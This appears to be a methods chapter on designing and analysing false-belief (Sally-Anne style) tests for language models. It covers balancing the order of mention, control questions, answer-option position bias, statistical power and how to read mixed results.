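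New stories can still favour one answer. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. To prevent this, each place should be the starting location in half the versions, so that Sean's book goes from the box to the basket in one and from the basket to the box in another. The stories should also leave out words like "yet" and "confusingly", which can hint that somebody is about to make a mistake.

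The next step is to vary which location is named first and which is named last independently of what the character saw, as Trott and colleagues did. This lets researchers measure both order rules and separate them from belief tracking, though it makes some sentences awkward. Telling some stories out of order would move the final mentions of the locations further apart and help reveal a weak preference for recent text.

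Each location should be mentioned equally often, so that a preference for the most frequent one can't explain the model's answers. A short program can count the mentions, including any in the question. Equal counts usually require a second object, such as Sean's sweater in the basket, which gives the model one more thing to track.

The comparison should test at least two verbs in the final sentence, because "thinks" can push answers towards the start location. "Will look for" is a reasonable second verb.

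A third location helps reveal guessing. Suppose each story also mentions a shelf twice, but never first or last. If a model guesses evenly among the three places and answers "shelf" 4% of the time, about 12% of its answers are guesses. This is a minimum, because a model that remembers the book was never on the shelf may guess only between the box and the basket.

A few extra false-belief stories could mention the shelf last, so that belief tracking predicts "box", reality bias predicts "basket", and the last-mention rule predicts "shelf". These stories can't replace the crossed ones, because a model that answers with the last place the book has been would still output "basket", as reality bias predicts.

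Each story has 32 versions because there are two options each for what Sean saw, the first-named location, the last-named location, the verb and the roles of the two containers. Twenty-five stories make 800 passages. For each verb, 100 of the false-belief passages name the start location last and 100 name the true location last.

### Control questions and hidden locations

Each passage also needs a memory question and a reality question. If a model answers both correctly but gives the true location as Sean's belief, it hasn't lost track of the book or given the last-mentioned place as every answer. Asking three questions about each of the 800 passages takes 2,400 runs.

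Each question should have its own conversation. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* asked models where the object really was and then where the character thought it was. If the first answer stays in the conversation, the true location becomes the last one mentioned, regardless of the order in the story.

Another set of versions should say only that Anna moved the book "somewhere else". If a model's answer is then that Sean thinks the book is in the basket, it can't be repeating a stated destination. Like the violin story, these versions need more than two places, and some should name the basket for an unrelated reason to replace the lost mention.

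Hu and colleagues also recommend giving the same stories to people instead of assuming that people would get them all right. If readers struggle with a passage told out of order, a model's errors on it may have little to do with beliefs.

### Word probabilities, written answers and reasoning

Word probabilities can reveal a shift too small to change the answer, so they suit small effects and small sets of stories. Most closed systems don't provide them in a usable form. Comparing probabilities also limits the result to the listed places, whereas a written answer can show confusion or state that the location isn't given in the story.

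Trott and colleagues used a compromise between the two when they retested instruction-tuned models with questions. They put each question in the model's own chat format but supplied the start of the reply, "David thinks the wine is in the", and then compared the probabilities of the two places as the next word.

*Bits or permutations* (2026) cites a study of multiple-choice questions in which, when written answers and first-word probabilities disagreed, the written answers were less sensitive to the order of the options. An order effect in the log-odds may therefore not appear in the answers that users see, so it's best to report both measures where possible.

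Written-out reasoning makes the order of mention harder to control. A model that reasons before answering names the box and the basket again, possibly in a different order, so the last place named before the answer may not be the last one named in the story. Direct answers are therefore better for finding out which rule a model follows, although answers given after reasoning are a better measure of how often it will be wrong in use.

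In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness*, Claude's scores on 14 altered stories averaged 0.71 with reasoning switched on and 0.50 with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude said that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes, but changed its answer to toys when asked why. The researchers gave partial credit for corrections like this. A study of bias should score the first answer separately, because the follow-up question may have prompted the model to reconsider.

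### The order of the options

A multiple-choice question adds another list of places after the story. If the options are always "(A) box, (B) basket", the basket is the last place named in every prompt, and balancing the story doesn't change that.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much the position of the right answer matters on a four-option test of general knowledge. They put the right answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions:

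| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference in six of the eight models tested but didn't remove it. *GYROval* (2026) also concludes that reasoning prompts don't eliminate option-order bias. The 56.9-point difference shows that worked examples can make the problem much worse, so the position of the right answer needs balancing in the examples too.

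*GYROval* recommends rotating the options, which doubles the number of runs for two options and triples it for three. With three options, rotation puts each place in each position once, but the box still comes before the basket in two of the three rotations. Using all six possible orders fixes this, and dividing them evenly among the passages avoids running every passage six times.

Li and colleagues always listed A first, so their results can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position. Asking the model to name the place, without listing options, avoids both preferences.

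### How many stories are enough

If the accuracies in the two orders are p₁ and p₂, and each order has n independent items, the standard error of the order gap is:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

This is largest when both accuracies are 50%, where it equals √(0.5/n). The table shows what that means for an observed gap of 0.10:

| Items per order | Largest standard error | 95% range for a gap of 0.10 |
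|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | −0.15 to 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.07 | −0.04 to 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.035 | 0.03 to 0.17 |

With 100 items per order and accuracy near 50%, a gap of 0.10 doesn't establish that order matters. It does rule out a strict last-mention rule, which would produce a gap of 1. The gap can't show whether a model has a reality bias, because that bias affects both orders equally. A study would need about 400 items per order to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10.

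The standard error is smaller when accuracy is high. If a model scores 95% in one order and 85% in the other, with 100 items per order, the range for the difference is about 0.02 to 0.18, so the same gap is significant.

It also helps to pair each passage with one that differs only in which location it names last. McNemar's test then uses only the pairs in which the model gets one passage right and the other wrong. Suppose that 100 pairs show an accuracy gap of 0.10 between the two orders. The p-value is 0.04 if 15 pairs favour one order and 5 favour the other, but 0.20 if the split is 30 to 20. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used this test to compare models' accuracy before and after shuffling the answer options.

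These calculations treat the passages as independent. But if a model treats every version of a story alike, 100 passages from 25 stories may provide only about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the largest standard error would then be 0.14. It is safer to calculate the gap for each story and estimate the standard error from the spread of those 25 gaps. Writing more stories therefore helps more than writing more versions, and running the same prompt 20 times cannot replace either.

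A non-significant gap is not enough to show that order has no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test can support that claim by checking whether the difference is reliably within a chosen margin. The LSAT paper planned such a test with a margin of two percentage points. For unpaired items with accuracy near 50%, even if the observed gap is exactly zero, a margin of ten points requires about 135 items per order, and a margin of two points requires about 3,400.

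### Working through a mixed result

Suppose an invented model gives these answers about Sean's belief, with 100 passages in each row:

| What Sean saw | Last-named location | Start location | True location | Third location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move | true | 19 | 78 | 3 |
| Missed the move | start | 43 | 54 | 3 |
| Saw the move | true | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| Saw the move | start | 27 | 70 | 3 |

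On the false-belief items, the order gap is 0.43 − 0.19 = 0.24, with a 95% range of about 0.12 to 0.36, so the last-named location has an effect.

With three places, a wrong answer no longer has to be the true location, so the earlier bound of 1 − 2A would overstate reality bias. Its replacement is the share of true-location answers minus the share of start-location answers, averaged over both orders. Here that is 0.66 − 0.31 = 0.35, with a range of about 0.23 to 0.47. Order effects and guessing evenly among the places cancel out in this figure, so they can't explain the excess of true-location answers.

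In both orders, the model also names the true location 16 percentage points more often when Sean saw the move. If each answer follows one rule, the belief-tracking share is 0.16, the reality-bias share is 0.35 + 0.16 = 0.51, the last-mention share is 0.24, and guesses make up the remaining 0.09. The model therefore shows both reality bias and a last-mention heuristic, and reality bias is the larger effect.

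The log-odds and the control questions are useful checks on these shares. If the model often answered that the book was still in the box at the end of the story, some of its errors would come from failing to track the book's location.

### From pattern to verdict

In the table below, accuracy means the average over both orders on false-belief items, unless noted otherwise. The verdicts apply when the study balanced which location was named first and the roles of the containers.

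| Result | Verdict | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap, accuracy near one half | An order rule, with little room for reality bias if the better order is nearly perfect | Whether accuracy is higher with the right answer last or first |
| No gap, accuracy far below one half | A pull towards the true location | Stories told out of order, to exclude the destination rule |
| Clear gap, accuracy well below one half | Both effects | The size of each, from the answers or the log-odds |
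| High accuracy on false- and true-belief items, small gap | Belief tracking | Whether the items are too easy to show a bias |
| High accuracy on false-belief items, many start-location answers on true-belief items | A familiar plot or a verb effect, which may hide a reality bias | Another verb and an unfamiliar plot |
| No gap, accuracy near one half | Undecided | The third location, for guessing, and the first-named location, for preferences that cancel |

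Of the models Steele and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fits the first row on the moved-object questions. Base Qwen2.5-7B fits the second row on the second-order questions, although it may have been reporting the wrong person's belief. Qwen2.5-3B falls between the rows on the painting items because it got most answers right but was clearly sensitive to order.

### Common misjudgements

The easiest mistake is to look only at average accuracy. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) put answer options in two random orders and found that, on questions with a graded scale, models gave the same answer in both orders only 58% to 78% of the time. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Studies that make this mistake usually report counterbalancing the order but give a single accuracy figure.

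Another mistake is to test only one order and assume the effect of the other. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model compare pairs of statements in both orders. In one study, the model favoured the second statement, despite earlier reports that it preferred the first option. In another, it had almost no overall preference. Yet reversing the order changed about 9% of its choices in both studies, compared with 1.4% when the researchers repeated identical requests. A correction based on one set of questions could therefore be wrong for another. This mistake is easy to spot in false belief studies where every sample story moves the object "from" one place "to" another.

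Researchers can also mistake the absence of an order effect for proof of reality bias, but guessing and perfect belief tracking produce no order effect either. Evidence of reality bias requires an excess of true-location answers in both orders and correct answers to the control questions. A paper has probably made this mistake if it reports a non-significant order effect without a confidence interval and then names reality bias as the cause.

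Results from small models may not apply to large ones, as Li and colleagues' table and Steele and colleagues' painting items both show. It is a warning sign when a paper's title refers to "language models" but all the models it tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Trott and colleagues are more careful and limit their claims to the models they tested.

### When the stories are too easy

Simple stories can no longer help distinguish between the explanations for many leading models, because those models rarely get them wrong. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness*, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, with and without reasoning, all scored perfectly on Sally-Anne stories about one person's belief. But there were only three stories, so even a model that gets 60% of such stories wrong would have a 6% chance of a perfect score. The painting items are stronger evidence, because GPT-4o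 and Gemini 2.5 each got all 60 right, which makes an error rate above about 5% unlikely.

Near-perfect accuracy leaves little room for an order effect to appear. A model with 98% accuracy can have a gap of at most four points between the two orders. *Bits or permutations* cites a study of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

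The same models are less reliable on other false belief tests. All five settings in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness* scored zero on one pair of altered stories, which the paper suggests are hard for a model that can't picture the scene. On the false-belief part of *OmniToM* (2026), which asks models to state characters' beliefs explicitly, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96.3 and GPT-5 scored 88.9.

Tasks that require action can be harder still. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give someone a particular belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of passing a false-belief task were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer questions. At that ratio, a model that answered 95% of the questions correctly would pass about 71% of the action tasks. GPT-5 did best overall but passed less than 80%.

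A failure on an action task may come from poor planning, so it is weak evidence of reality bias. Longer stories with more moves would be a better way to make the test harder, if they keep the order of mention balanced and include control questions for each added move. Results from You and colleagues suggest that this is possible, since even GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were in a group of models that often missed questions about one person's belief when they had to answer directly.
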